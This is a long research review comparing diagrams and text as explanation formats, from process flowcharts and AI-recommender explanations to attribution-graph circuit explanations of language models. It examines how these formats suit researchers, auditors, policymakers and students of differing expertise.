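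The text version consisted of three lists rather than an ordinary written explanation. One list gave the activities, another gave the rules, and the third showed which rules applied to which activities. To check a single activity, students had to move between the lists and remember what they had found. The researchers attribute this extra effort to split attention. Only the text version caused it, because the diagram drew each rule between the activities it concerned.

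The three process experiments each used a different kind of text: numbered steps, a dense paragraph and a set of linked lists. Only the numbered steps clearly helped untrained readers, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that the numbering was responsible. Comparing a carefully designed diagram with a poorly organised text can help someone choose between those two documents, but it is much less useful for choosing between diagrams and text in general.

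### When to leave out the text

The training studies with wiring diagrams suggest leaving out explanatory text once people can understand the diagram without it. The process experiments show two problems with making this a rule for workplace documents. Untrained readers may learn little from the diagram alone, and even trained readers may want the text for some tasks.

In both lines of research, untrained readers, including beginners in the wiring study, did poorly with a bare diagram, so the laboratory evidence never supported giving one to everybody. The Sydney results also show that untrained readers can learn from text without a diagram and may then be able to use the diagram too. This fits the notation-literacy account.

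The disagreement about experts is harder to settle because the experiments added text in different ways. The wiring study put text on the diagram, where trained readers could hardly avoid it, while the process experiments used a separate account of the whole procedure. Trained students did not do significantly worse after reading the separate account, and those who started with it learned more when they moved on to the flowcharts. Text can therefore be unhelpful when it labels every part of a diagram but harmless, or useful, when presented separately.

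A company that gives experts only a flowchart also assumes that they will use it for the tasks that flowcharts suit. In the auditing experiment, both novices and experts did better with the flowchart on search and with the text on recall, and expertise made almost no difference on either task. Even if we discount the recall result because of how the researchers tested it, the flowchart's large advantage in search did not carry over to problem solving. An auditor who finds a step quickly with a flowchart may need something else to judge what could go wrong there.

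Earlier work with auditing materials also gives some support for providing both formats. Ritchi and colleagues list a 2009 study by Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau in which flowcharts plus written documentation worked better than written documentation alone for finding missing controls. In another study on their list, students assessing business risks were about equally accurate with a diagram or a written account, but faster with the written account.

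None of these experiments tested policymakers. Like policymakers, the untrained students in Sydney didn't know the notation, but policymakers have to make decisions, often with advisers who can explain a difficult document. Research on how policymakers read charts, such as the figures in climate reports, would apply only partly, because most educated adults learned at school to read the axes on a chart of temperature by year, while a process diagram requires them to know what its boxes, diamonds and arrows mean. The Sydney results suggest giving such readers the text first and the diagram afterwards, but whether this leads to better decisions is untested.

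## User studies of visual and textual AI explanations

Software that recommends a book or estimates a patient's risk of disease can explain its output with a chart or a sentence. Readers of a process description mainly want to know how the process works, but readers of an AI explanation also have to decide whether to accept the output. Researchers therefore often measure trust and satisfaction as well as understanding, and sometimes instead of it. Adadi and Berrada surveyed 381 papers on explainable AI in 2018 and found that only about 5 percent focused on testing explanations with people.

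Both the content and the format of an explanation can affect readers. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) examine both in explanations of a tool that assesses cancer risk. A fair test of format keeps the content the same, which is difficult because a sentence usually leaves out much of what a chart shows.

### The same facts in colour and in sentences

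*Visual or Textual* (Ul Ain, Chatti and colleagues, 2026) tried to keep the content of the visual and textual explanations the same. It studied a program that recommends YouTube videos and Wikipedia articles to students. A student marks the concepts she doesn't understand in a document, and the program looks for videos and articles on similar topics.

The visual explanation gave each marked concept a colour. A coloured band beside a video showed how similar the video was to each concept, and key phrases in its description were coloured to match the closest concept. Clicking a phrase opened a bar chart. The textual explanation gave the same similarity scores in sentences built from a template.

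The researchers recruited 54 adults through universities and academic networks in Germany, Pakistan and Iran. Everyone used both versions in random order and filled in the same questionnaire after each. The table shows the average ratings.

| | Text | Visual | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the explanation (of 5) | 3.85 | 3.98 | No |
| Transparency (of 5) | 3.85 | 3.94 | No |
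| Trust (of 7) | 5.28 | 5.64 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (of 5) | 4.01 | 4.21 | Yes |

When asked directly, 46 of the 54 participants preferred the visual version and six preferred the text. But their ratings of the two versions differed much less than this majority suggests, and were almost equal on transparency, the rating closest to understanding.

All four ratings are opinions, and participants did not have to predict what the program would recommend or explain how it worked. Ul Ain and colleagues conclude that the visual version led to more "appropriate trust", which means relying on the program when it is right and recognising when it is wrong. But their questionnaire measured how much people trusted the program, not whether they could spot a bad recommendation, so the higher score could equally reflect too much trust.

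The two versions differed in more than format. The text version used bold type instead of colour and hid its similarity scores behind a button. Several people said they liked the colours or not having to click, so a text version with visible scores and some colour might have narrowed the gap.

This study is unusually useful for examining expertise because the researchers measured something close to both subject knowledge and notation literacy. They asked participants two questions about how well they understood recommender systems and four about how familiar they were with data visualisations. Neither kind of knowledge significantly changed how the format affected any of the four ratings.

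This is limited evidence against an expertise reversal in people's preferences. The researchers chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed a small interaction. They suggest that neither kind of knowledge mattered because both versions were deliberately simple, which fits the element-interactivity account.

### Preferring the graph, scoring higher with text

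In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems*, Delarue, Bertrand and Viard (2024) found that the explanation format people preferred was not the one they understood best. They used a program that recommended books, and began by interviewing 12 people about a diagram whose lines connected readers to the books they had rated.

The four people who knew most about AI generally found the diagram easy to interpret and saw no need to put it into words, although some of them couldn't tell how similar they were to the other readers. People who knew little about AI tended to ignore the lines and look for things they already knew, such as the author or genre. The researchers therefore redesigned the graph so that each node was a book, its colour showed characteristics such as genre, and thicker lines joined books with more readers in common.

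They then tested the new graph with 66 people, who described their own knowledge of AI. The researchers classed 23 as experts, 32 as "insiders" with moderate knowledge, and 11 as non-experts. Each person picked a favourite set of ten books and received one recommendation with three explanations, in random order:

- **Text:** a sentence stating that the book was similar to three books in the person's reading history.
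- **Graph:** the redesigned network of books.
- **Chart:** bars produced with SHAP, a widely used method that scores how much each input pushed the output up or down.

The researchers measured what they called objective understanding by asking people how strongly they agreed with three statements about how the program had chosen the book. Scores were higher with the text than with the graph (p = 0.046), and neither differed significantly from the chart. Yet when people ranked the three explanations, 29 put the graph first and 24 put it second. The ranking did not depend significantly on how much they knew about AI.

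The preference is clearer than the difference in understanding. One of the three statements was that the program had recommended the book because it was similar to books the person had chosen, which nearly repeated the text explanation. Another was that preferences shared with other readers counted only a little. The graph's lines showed shared readers, so someone who read them correctly had reason to disagree with that statement. The researchers averaged the ratings, so a correct reading of the graph would have lowered the score unless they reversed the scale for that statement.

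The measure may therefore have favoured the text, as with the fill-in-the-blank test for auditors. People also said they understood the recommendation about equally well with all three explanations, so neither their self-rated understanding nor their preference matched the measured result.

### Other cases where liking and understanding differ

An earlier study, *Visual, textual or hybrid* (Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert, 2021), gave experts and lay users visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions. It found a similar gap, this time with a clear difference between the two groups. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but understood the textual ones better.

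The researchers then combined the two formats. The combined explanations led to more correct understanding than visual ones alone, especially among lay users, and were no harder to use. But as in the wiring study, the researchers did not compare the combination with text alone, so the improvement may have come entirely from the text.

Another online experiment, with 280 people, varied an explanation's content separately from its format. Participants saw a model's predictions about either a person's risk of obesity or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Some received scores showing how much each fact about the person contributed to the prediction, some received a rule (a set of conditions that usually leads to the prediction), and some learned which changes would have led to a different prediction. The researchers presented each kind of explanation as either bars or a bulleted list, and a control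 group saw only the prediction.

Participants then had to pick out the facts the model had used. On the obesity task, the better format depended on the content of the explanation, even with the same readers. Those with lists found more of the relevant facts when the explanation was a set of scores or a rule, while those with bars found more when it described possible changes. The reoffending task showed no significant pattern like this.

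Content also affected the accuracy of people's choices more than format did. On the obesity task, about 90 percent of the facts a typical participant picked were correct when the explanation was a rule. With the description of changes, about 30 percent were correct, which was no better than with no explanation. Format made no significant difference to this measure.

On the obesity task, when the model had contradicted someone's first guess, people who saw bars became more confident in their final answer than those who saw lists. But the model was right only about 78 percent of the time, so more confidence was not necessarily an improvement. The researchers recorded participants' education but not their knowledge of AI, so it is unclear whether technical users would have reacted differently.

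People sometimes respond better to text than to pictures. In 2019, Kouki and colleagues found textual explanations more persuasive than visual ones. Van Berkel and colleagues found that people judged a system less fair when its explanation was a scatterplot rather than text. Colourful, interactive displays may be popular for reasons that don't apply to every diagram.

People's opinions about detail can also be misleading. In the study of video recommendations, 36 of the 54 participants called the most detailed explanations unnecessary, and Ul Ain and colleagues conclude that an explanation of this kind doesn't have to be complete. That may be right for choosing a video, but when Kulesza and colleagues varied the completeness and accuracy of a music recommender's explanations, people understood the system better with the fuller ones. The researchers had expected so much detail to confuse them.

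An auditor's goal is more like understanding the system than choosing a video. If a company kept only the explanations its auditors said they liked, it might remove information they needed to find a fault.

### Did experts need another format?

If expertise reversal applied here as it does with wiring diagrams, lay users should need the text and experts should do better with the picture alone. Szymanski and colleagues' results agree with the prediction for lay users. Delarue and colleagues' results are closer to the opposite of the prediction, since text led to significantly higher understanding scores than the graph among experts (p = 0.022), but not among insiders or non-experts.

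The researchers report no test of whether the advantage of text changed with expertise. The same advantage could have gone undetected among the non-experts because there were only 11 of them. A small sample is a less convincing explanation for the 32 insiders, who outnumbered the experts. The safest conclusion is that experts did not do better with the graph.

Delarue and colleagues suggest that experts had firmer ideas about how recommender systems work. A detailed graph could contradict those ideas, whereas a vague sentence about similar books fit almost any of them. If so, the text only gave experts less to disagree with and didn't explain the program better. That would be a poor reason to prefer text when the purpose is to find out whether experts' ideas are wrong.

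The most direct report of experts finding text redundant comes from *eXplainMR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a headset program that teaches trainees to take ultrasound images of the heart. The trainee moves a controller over a desk as if it were an ultrasound probe. The program explains each recommended movement with text comparing the current image with the target, labels on the image itself, and a three-dimensional view of the heart.

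Sixteen medical students, residents and fellows took part, all with some ultrasound training. Half used the full program, and the other half got a version that used arrows and a shadow to show them how to move the probe but didn't explain why. Among the six people in each group who had completed the task before training, the average time to find the right view fell from 233 to 63 seconds with explanations and from 121 to 54 seconds without them. The difference in improvement was not significant, and the group with explanations had more room to improve because it started much slower.

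In interviews, novices said that labelled images helped them more than text with the same message. More experienced trainees also preferred visuals, in their case subtle cues, and called the detailed text redundant and overwhelming. Their complaint resembles expertise reversal, but the interviews don't show a crossover because both groups preferred pictures.

The complaint also came from very few people. In the published list of participants, only two of those who received the explanations had taken more than 20 ultrasound views. One first-year resident with 20 views said the text helped her put the movements into words, which fits the idea that text is more useful early on. But the experiment compared explanations to arrows, so it can't show how much anyone learned from the text as opposed to the pictures.

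The text also repeated what the labels showed and anatomy that an experienced trainee already knew. Wang and colleagues did not test a text-only version, so the interviews can't separate these two kinds of redundancy.

The program's explanations also covered the heart and the movement of the probe, not how the software had reached its recommendation. A fellow who has taken 300 ultrasound views has practised what the text describes. A software engineer who uses a book recommender may know a lot about AI but nothing about how that program works, so an explanation that is redundant for the fellow may be new to the engineer.

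### Reading too much into an explanation

Researchers tested four kinds of AI explanation and found that two of the easiest to understand were especially prone to misinterpretation. One scored the importance of each input, and the other was a picture of which inputs lead to which outputs. People drew conclusions from both about things they did not cover. For example, someone who learns that age counted heavily in one patient's prediction might assume that it does for every patient.

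People's confidence matched their accuracy on what an explanation conveyed, but they were overconfident about their mistaken conclusions. A test covering only the stated information would not detect this overconfidence. Neither would a satisfaction survey, because people who have misread an explanation may be content with it.

Technical knowledge could help people notice what a chart leaves out, but it could also mislead them if they fill the gaps with what they know about other systems. Delarue and colleagues suggest that experts may over-analyse graphs to make them agree with what they already know, and that people with moderate knowledge may trust graphs too much. They proposed both ideas after seeing the ratings. Testing them would require asking people with and without technical training questions that the AI explanation doesn't answer, with "can't tell" as the correct response.

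### Small systems with few parts

The AI explanations in these studies are far smaller than an attribution graph. The obesity model used 15 facts about each person, and the graph of a ten-book reading history with one recommendation has about 11 nodes. A sentence can name three similar books without leaving out much that matters to the reader, but a written description of a circuit with hundreds of nodes has to leave out most of them. Its quality therefore depends heavily on what the writer chooses to include.

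Most of these explanations also connect inputs to an output and omit the steps between them. A bar can show that a family history of obesity pushed a prediction upwards without showing what the model did with that fact. A reader can understand each bar separately, but has to follow a chain of features in a circuit explanation. According to the element-interactivity account, format and expertise should matter more for such a chain, so the lack of an interaction in the study of video recommendations is weak evidence about circuits.

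The labels were also familiar, since even people who know nothing about AI know what a book or a family history is. In a language model, a researcher or another program labels each feature after looking at examples, and someone without training can't easily tell when a label fits poorly.

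## Circuit explanations for researchers and for overseers

Specialists and overseers both depend on someone's decisions about which parts of an attribution graph to leave out, which to group together and what to call them. Specialists can check those decisions by clicking through the graph, but overseers usually receive only the final prose explanation.

### What each group receives now

Ameisen and colleagues built an interactive interface for exploring attribution graphs. A node's position shows which token it belongs to and how early or late in the computation it is active. Clicking on a node shows the passages where its feature is most active and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. The researcher can then follow the strongest arrows, select the nodes that seem to matter and merge them into supernodes.

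The public website Neuronpedia offers similar graphs for open models. Anyone can type in a prompt, get a graph a few seconds later and share it through a link. Neuronpedia later added steering, which lets users turn a node or a whole supernode up or down to see how the model's answer changes. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler interface for academic researchers, who can also define and test their own groups.

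These interfaces hide most of the explanatory text until the reader asks for it, so specialists can skip what they already know. But learning to use them takes time. Lindsey and colleagues call their own interface fairly complex, and a report on Neuronpedia by researchers from five organisations comes with a two-part video series called "Attribution Graphs for Dummies".

Explanations written for specialists also contain a lot of prose. Lindsey and colleagues present all their main results as simplified drawings with written explanations, so readers can follow the paper without opening the interactive graphs. They evidently don't expect other researchers to understand the results from the graphs alone.

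Overseers see much less of the diagrams than researchers do. Anthropic's post about the same research explains near the start that people don't program language models directly, and that developers don't understand most of what the models do. Circuit researchers already know this, but a policymaker may need it to understand the rest. AI companies also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found, mostly in prose with tables and charts of test results.

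Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and to request access to them, including their source code. It does not require companies to explain a model's circuits, so an evaluator who wants an explanation has to decide what to ask for, including the format.

### How a graph becomes a few sentences

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, traced how Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Turning a graph like this into a short explanation takes four steps:

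1. Software prunes the graph by removing the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer.
2. A person or a language model labels the remaining features after looking at text that activates them.
3. A person or a program groups features with similar roles into supernodes.
4. Someone describes the supernodes and the connections between them in sentences.

Every step loses information. With their usual settings, Ameisen and colleagues prune about 90 percent of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20 percent less of the model's behaviour. Birardi and Paulo's graph still had 1,182 features after pruning.

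Labelling is easiest for features near the input, which respond to particular words, and near the output, which make particular words more likely. Features in between tend to be more abstract. Even a simple-looking feature can mislead someone who sees it on only one prompt. In the Dallas graph, one feature is active on the word "is", but when Birardi and Paulo tried it on five other prompts, it was most active on a "the" right before "capital". They concluded that it prepares the model to produce "capital".

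Grouping features into supernodes also takes judgement. Ameisen and colleagues put a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to "Michael Jordan" into a supernode about Michael Jordan, because only its response to the name mattered for the prompt. This makes the diagram clearer, but someone who sees only the supernode can't tell that the feature has another meaning.

Birardi and Paulo compared their automatic grouping with a drawing a person made for the same prompt. In the table, "completeness" is the share of the influence on the grouped features that comes from other grouped features. "Replacement" is the share of the influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through the grouped features.

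| | Human drawing | Automatic grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Features grouped | 21 | 458 |
| Supernodes | 5 | 8 |
| Completeness | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Replacement | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Successful swaps (of 49) | 38 | 40 |

The last row comes from an intervention test on prompts about cities in the other 49 states. The researchers turned down the features for each state and turned up those for Austin, Dallas and Texas. The answer changed to Austin for 38 states with the human grouping, 40 with the automatic one, and none with random sets of features.

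About 70 percent of the influence therefore bypasses the human drawing, yet its 21 features are nearly as good at changing the answer as the 458 in the automatic grouping. Readers might dismiss the drawing if they knew only the replacement score, or think it nearly complete if they knew only the swap results. A sentence can state both facts, which the boxes and arrows don't show.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) estimate in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating a graph by hand takes a researcher one to two hours. They had a language model describe each feature, sort the 50 most influential ones into named groups, assign the rest and tidy the result. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. At that price, an auditor could receive hundreds of labelled graphs that no researcher had checked.

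### Scoring labels without human readers

Arora and colleagues tested whether the model-written labels in their ADAG system are as good as an expert's. They used eight groups of features that researchers had picked out by hand in the Dallas circuit. One expert annotator and a language model each described the groups after seeing the same examples. Another model then used each description to predict how much each word in a set of prompts had contributed to the group's activity. In a separate test for outputs, a model predicted how strongly the group raised or lowered the chance of each possible answer.

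The score is the correlation between the predictions and the measured values. A perfect description would score 1, and a useless one about 0. The table shows three of the eight groups and the overall average.

| Group | Inputs: human | Inputs: model | Outputs: human | Outputs: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Say "Austin" | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
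| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

For inputs, the expert scored higher on four groups and the model on the other four. For outputs, the model scored higher on seven and tied on one. But the model wrote 20 descriptions of each group, and the researchers kept the one that scored best. They mention no such selection for the expert, so the comparison favours the model.

These scores don't measure how well people understand the descriptions, because a model did all the reading. A long list of words might help a model predict numbers and still be hard for an auditor to understand. One of ADAG's descriptions, for a group related to Ohio and Oklahoma, calls Wichita and Fargo state names, although both are cities. Arora and colleagues also use another model to condense the descriptions into labels of a few words for people to read, but the scores don't cover that step.

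Patel and colleagues scored their groups in a similar way, using 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In one test, a model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature from a list of ten that belonged to that group. It chose correctly 67 percent of the time with the human-made groups and 81 percent with automatic groups of a similar size. When it had to recognise passages that activate the group, it scored 82 percent with both.

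The first result may partly reflect how the features were grouped. The automatic method groups features by their descriptions, and the test is to pick the description that fits. People also consider the prompt and the surrounding features, so they may group features that play the same role but have different descriptions. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that human annotators use more context and that their own labels for arithmetic circuits were too coarse to capture the known steps.

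### The Dallas circuit in four forms

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, processes the Dallas prompt. The pruned graph is the fullest form of the explanation a reader could get, but the reader has to open each node to see what it means.

The supernode graph reduces this to a few labelled boxes. Its main paths are:

- Dallas → Texas → say "Austin"
- capital → say a capital → say "Austin"
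- Dallas → say "Austin"

The last path is a shortcut that skips Texas. The model used it alongside the two-step route.

In the integrated format, each box also contains a short explanation. The wording below is an example, but the test results in it come from Lindsey and colleagues.

| Box | Text on the box |
|---|---|
| Dallas | Responds to "Dallas" in the prompt. |
| Texas | Represents the state. Weakens when researchers turn down the Dallas box. |
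| Capital | Responds to "capital" in the prompt. |
| Say a capital | Makes the names of capital cities more likely. Hardly changes when researchers turn down the Dallas box. |
| Say "Austin" | Makes the answer "Austin" more likely. |

A prose version might read:

> The model completes this sentence with "Austin" by representing the state as Texas and combining this with the request for a capital. It also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered "Sacramento". This explanation covers one prompt and leaves out much of the model's computation.

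The next table lists what four readers might gain from these forms. Its entries are inferred from the experiments on other kinds of diagrams, because nobody has tested these readers on this circuit.

| Reader | New | Redundant | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit researcher | What the model did on this prompt | The meaning of nodes and arrows | Individual features, in every form except the pruned graph |
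| Machine-learning engineer | The intermediate step, and how researchers tested it | What tokens and layers are | A key to the symbols, in all three diagrams |
| Auditor | The intermediate step, and evidence for it | That Austin is the capital of Texas | How often the model works this way, and who checked |
| Policymaker | That a model has internal steps that researchers can test | That Austin is the capital of Texas | What the finding means for a decision |

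Of the four, only the circuit researcher can do much with the pruned graph. For example, she may want to check whether the Texas box contains features about neighbouring states, which the other forms don't show. Reading the prose first could still help her, because she would learn which hypothesis to test.

Like the electrician who trained on a different set of symbols, the engineer may need only a one-line key to find the supernode graph useful.

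The best format for the auditor depends on her task. To find out whether the model took a patient's age into account, she has to search for a path from one box to another. In the auditing experiment, flowcharts were much better than text for this kind of search, but most participants had used such diagrams before. To judge whether the evidence supports the company's claim, she needs the test results more than the path.

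A policymaker probably doesn't need to know about the "say a capital" box. She can learn from the prose version that the model reached the answer by first identifying Texas, and that researchers confirmed this by changing the model. But prose would usually be less adequate than it is in the Dallas example, where the circuit has few steps and everyone already understands the topic.

### What a specialist already knows

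Researchers need labels or examples alongside an attribution graph, although the wiring experiments might seem to show that specialists should get the graph without any text. An electrician who knows the symbol for a switch knows what it means in every diagram, but a node in an attribution graph has no fixed meaning. Knowing what nodes and arrows are doesn't tell a researcher what a particular feature responds to, no matter how many graphs she has seen.

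One of the graphs that Patel and colleagues found in an automated search shows the difference. The prompt was about a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Many of the active features related to rivers, although the prompt never mentioned water. When the researchers let the model generate more text, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests it was already preparing to name a river. A specialist doesn't need a note explaining that an arrow shows influence, but she does need labels on the nodes to see that they relate to rivers.

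For a specialist, only the text explaining the notation is redundant. The labels, the description of this circuit and the test results are all new to her. If expertise reversal applies here, it supports removing the explanation of arrows and supernodes from her version, rather than all the text.

There are still reasons to give the researcher a different format. Some circuits become familiar, such as the Dallas circuit, which is now a standard example. A researcher who has seen it many times can probably recognise it from the arrangement of the boxes, as the electrician recognises the starter circuit, so the text on each box would repeat what she knows. Written labels may also discourage her from checking the features herself, which would matter because Ameisen and colleagues generally found automatic labels less reliable than human ones.

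The two groups also read for different purposes. A researcher looking for something nobody has noticed needs to see what the summary left out. An overseer usually starts with a claim, such as that a model doesn't use a patient's ethnicity, and wants to know how well the evidence supports it. The two would need different amounts of detail even if they could read the graph equally well, so a difference in what they need isn't necessarily expertise reversal.

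Giving overseers less structure also has a drawback, because someone who reads only the prose can't see whether the writer overlooked a path. A short summary could easily omit the shortcut from Dallas to Austin and still be clear and mostly correct. A small supernode graph next to the prose would make this kind of omission easier to notice, at least for a reader who knows what the arrows mean.

### Warnings that both groups need

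A circuit explanation simplified for overseers still needs to include how far it can be trusted. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. A company that showed an auditor three clear circuits without mentioning this would mislead the auditor about how often the method works.

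The graphs also have gaps that a finished drawing may hide. An error node stands for the part of the model's activity that the features fail to reproduce, and nobody can interpret it. The method doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. A graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why attention moved it there. A general warning about this gap can be redundant for a specialist, who probably knows about it already, but essential for an overseer, who won't. Neither will know in advance how large the error is on a particular prompt.

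Test results can also be hard to interpret. When Lindsey and colleagues turn a feature up or down, their procedure guarantees that some effects on nearby features will match the graph, so they give most weight to whether the model's output changes. For an overseer, "the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento" is easier to understand and better evidence than a list of features that weakened as predicted.

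ADAG's study of harmful medical advice shows what can go wrong when someone relies on labels alone. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has five pills left over from breakfast and can't remember which one to take next. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, sometimes recommends taking all five. Arora and colleagues sorted the features involved into 20 groups, then switched off or doubled each group while the model wrote 50 answers. A second model judged 28 percent of the answers harmful when no group was altered. The table shows how that percentage changed for four of the groups.

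| Label of the group | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The "pills safety redirect" group behaves as its label suggests, since harmful answers became much more common without it. The label "medication safety deflection" also sounds protective, but switching that group off eliminated the harmful answers. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the rate of harmful answers. With 50 answers per test, the change from 28 to 38 percent could be due to chance, but the changes to 0 and 56 percent are probably too large for that.

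The labels summarise which words activate a group and which words it promotes at the start of the answer. They don't describe the group's effect on the whole answer, which can be different. An auditor who saw only the labels might recommend strengthening "medication safety deflection" to make the model safer, but the test results don't support that. A specialist could make the same mistake, because knowing the notation doesn't help them spot a misleading label.

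The same group can also have different labels. The paper calls one group in the pill study "urgent medication reminders" in one place and "medical pronouns" in another. In the study of state capitals, it labels one group "not[factual city answers]" in the test results and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the list of descriptions. A reader who sees only one label can't tell that another was possible. Researchers can open the features and judge the labels for themselves, so overseers may need a warning about the labels more than researchers do.

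Another risk is reading too much into one prompt, as users of simpler AI explanations did. The evidence for the Dallas circuit does extend to similar questions. Patel and colleagues found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. Turning these groups down made the correct answer less likely, and turning them up made it more likely. A manual check of the other three prompts found that the method had missed the relevant features in two and that the pruned graph for the third contained none.

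The results are less consistent beyond capitals. Birardi and Paulo could redirect the model's answer in 73 percent of swaps between states and 78 percent of swaps between book characters and their authors. The rate fell to 42 percent for products and the founders of the companies that make them, and to 19 percent for paintings and their painters' first names. A reader who saw only an explanation of the Dallas prompt would not learn that the results vary this much.

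Even for state capitals, a tidy circuit on one prompt doesn't mean the model will answer the next prompt correctly. Arora and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent on the Dallas question. On a similar question whose answer was Atlanta, when they switched off groups that made little difference, the model usually gave "Georgia" about 63 percent and "Atlanta" about 34 percent. It may have been about to name the state instead of the capital. An auditor who had seen only the Dallas graph would have no reason to suspect this.

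All these warnings can be short, and they can give researchers and policymakers the same information in different words. A researcher may want to know that the replacement score is 0.30, while a policymaker needs to hear that the drawing accounts for less than a third of the influence on the answer.

### A test with computer science students

No published experiment seems to have shown the same circuit in different formats to people with different levels of expertise. The closest is *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), which tested a tool that explains several ways of analysing a language model, including circuit tracing, each on its own page. Eighteen undergraduate computer science students used the tool, rated each page and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Most described themselves as novices or had moderate experience with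 language models.

Students rated the circuit page and a page on another method significantly higher than a page that used a heatmap, which they found harder to use. The pages explained different things, so the ratings don't show that circuits are easier to understand than heatmaps.

Students with more experience of language models did not score significantly higher on the questions (a correlation of 0.30, p = 0.23). The researchers suggest that the tool helped novices nearly catch up with the others. But with 18 people, only a correlation of about 0.47 or higher would have been significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage. The students with intermediate experience answered 98 percent of the questions correctly and the experts answered all of them, so scores had almost no room to rise with experience.

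The result suggests that computer science students can answer basic questions about a circuit trace without much experience of language models. It can't show whether they would have done better with prose, or whether the explanations hindered the experts, because everyone used the same version of each page. The students also already knew how to program, and even the novices among them probably had a background closer to the machine-learning engineer's than to that of a regulator trained in law.

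## Matching the format to the reader and testing the match

Two versions of an explanation help only if each reader gets the right one. Job titles are a rough guide, since one auditor may have trained as an engineer and another as a lawyer. Self-ratings can also mislead, as with the laptop buyers who called themselves knowledgeable and then found the technical terms confusing. A long exam would be more accurate, but few professionals would take one before reading a report.

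### Measuring knowledge in a few seconds

Kalyuga and Sweller developed a much quicker test. According to *Assessment of Task-Specific Expertise*, they modeled it on classic experiments with chess players. You can tell a lot about what a strong player knows from what she can do with a position in a few seconds.

In the first-step version of the test, a person sees a problem briefly and writes only the next step towards solving it. Given 3*x* − 5 = 7, for example, a beginner might write 3*x* = 7 + 5, while someone fluent in algebra might write *x* = 4. Skipping steps is a sign of greater expertise. In algebra, geometry and arithmetic word problems, scores on the rapid tests correlated with scores on traditional tests at up to 0.92, and the rapid tests took as little as a fifth of the time.

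This doesn't work well when a problem has several reasonable next steps. In rapid verification, people instead see possible steps and quickly judge whether each one is right. Kalyuga (2006), in *Validating a Rapid Verification Method for Cognitive Diagnosis*, tried this with 33 university students. One problem was to find the velocity relative to the ground of a swimmer moving at 3 metres per second across a wave that travels at 8. Students took about three seconds to judge each step.

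Scores on the rapid tests correlated at 0.71 with scores on a full assessment, in which students were filmed solving the problems while thinking aloud. For a second set of tasks, about graphs, the correlation was 0.75. The rapid tests took less than a third as long as the full assessment.

Even with correlations this high, the rapid test and the full assessment would place only 75 to 77 percent of readers in the same group, assuming scores follow a bell curve and each test splits readers at its median. About one reader in four would get the version meant for the other group.

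### Tutors that adjust the amount of help

In 2004, Kalyuga and Sweller built the first-step test into an algebra tutor for high school students. A rapid test at the start determined how much of each solution the tutor worked out for the student. After each stage, another test determined whether the student repeated the stage or moved on to problems with fewer steps worked out.

The researchers paired each of these students with one in a comparison group, who followed the partner's sequence whether or not it suited them. The students with the adaptive tutor gained more knowledge, with an effect size of 0.46. In a 2005 study that also took account of how difficult students found the tasks, the effect size was 0.55.

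The comparison students had not taken the rapid tests during the lessons, and taking tests can itself improve learning. Renkl, Skuballa and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Rapid Assessments and Adaptive Restudy Prompts in Multimedia Learning*, checked whether the testing might explain the benefit. They gave 52 university students a lesson on cell division, and half of the students also judged 36 rapid true-or-false statements during it. Those students averaged 34.4 points on the final test and the others 37.8, not a significant difference.

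A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of the statements runs from −0.85 to 0.25, so the tests alone probably don't account for a gain of 0.46. But the students received no feedback on their answers, and a lesson on cell division differs from algebra practice, where the test questions are also exercises.

A bigger problem is that following someone else's sequence is a weak comparison. The result shows that a poor match does some harm, but a designer needs to know whether matching works better than giving everyone the best single version. The same problem affects a more recent trial. *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Tithi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing examples for 113 students in a university mathematics course. In guided examples, students filled in the missing justifications of a correct proof. In "buggy"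 examples, they found and corrected errors.

One version of the tutor gave buggy examples to students who seemed to know the rules better, another used a policy learned from earlier students' data, and a third chose at random. Average scores on the final problems were 72.3, 72.5 and 65.7 out of 100, respectively. Both adaptive versions did significantly better than the random one, and their advantage did not differ significantly between students with more and less prior knowledge.

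However, about 93 percent of the examples the learned policy chose were guided. The policy did as well as the version that matched examples to students' knowledge, so giving guided examples to everyone might have worked just as well. The researchers didn't test that option.

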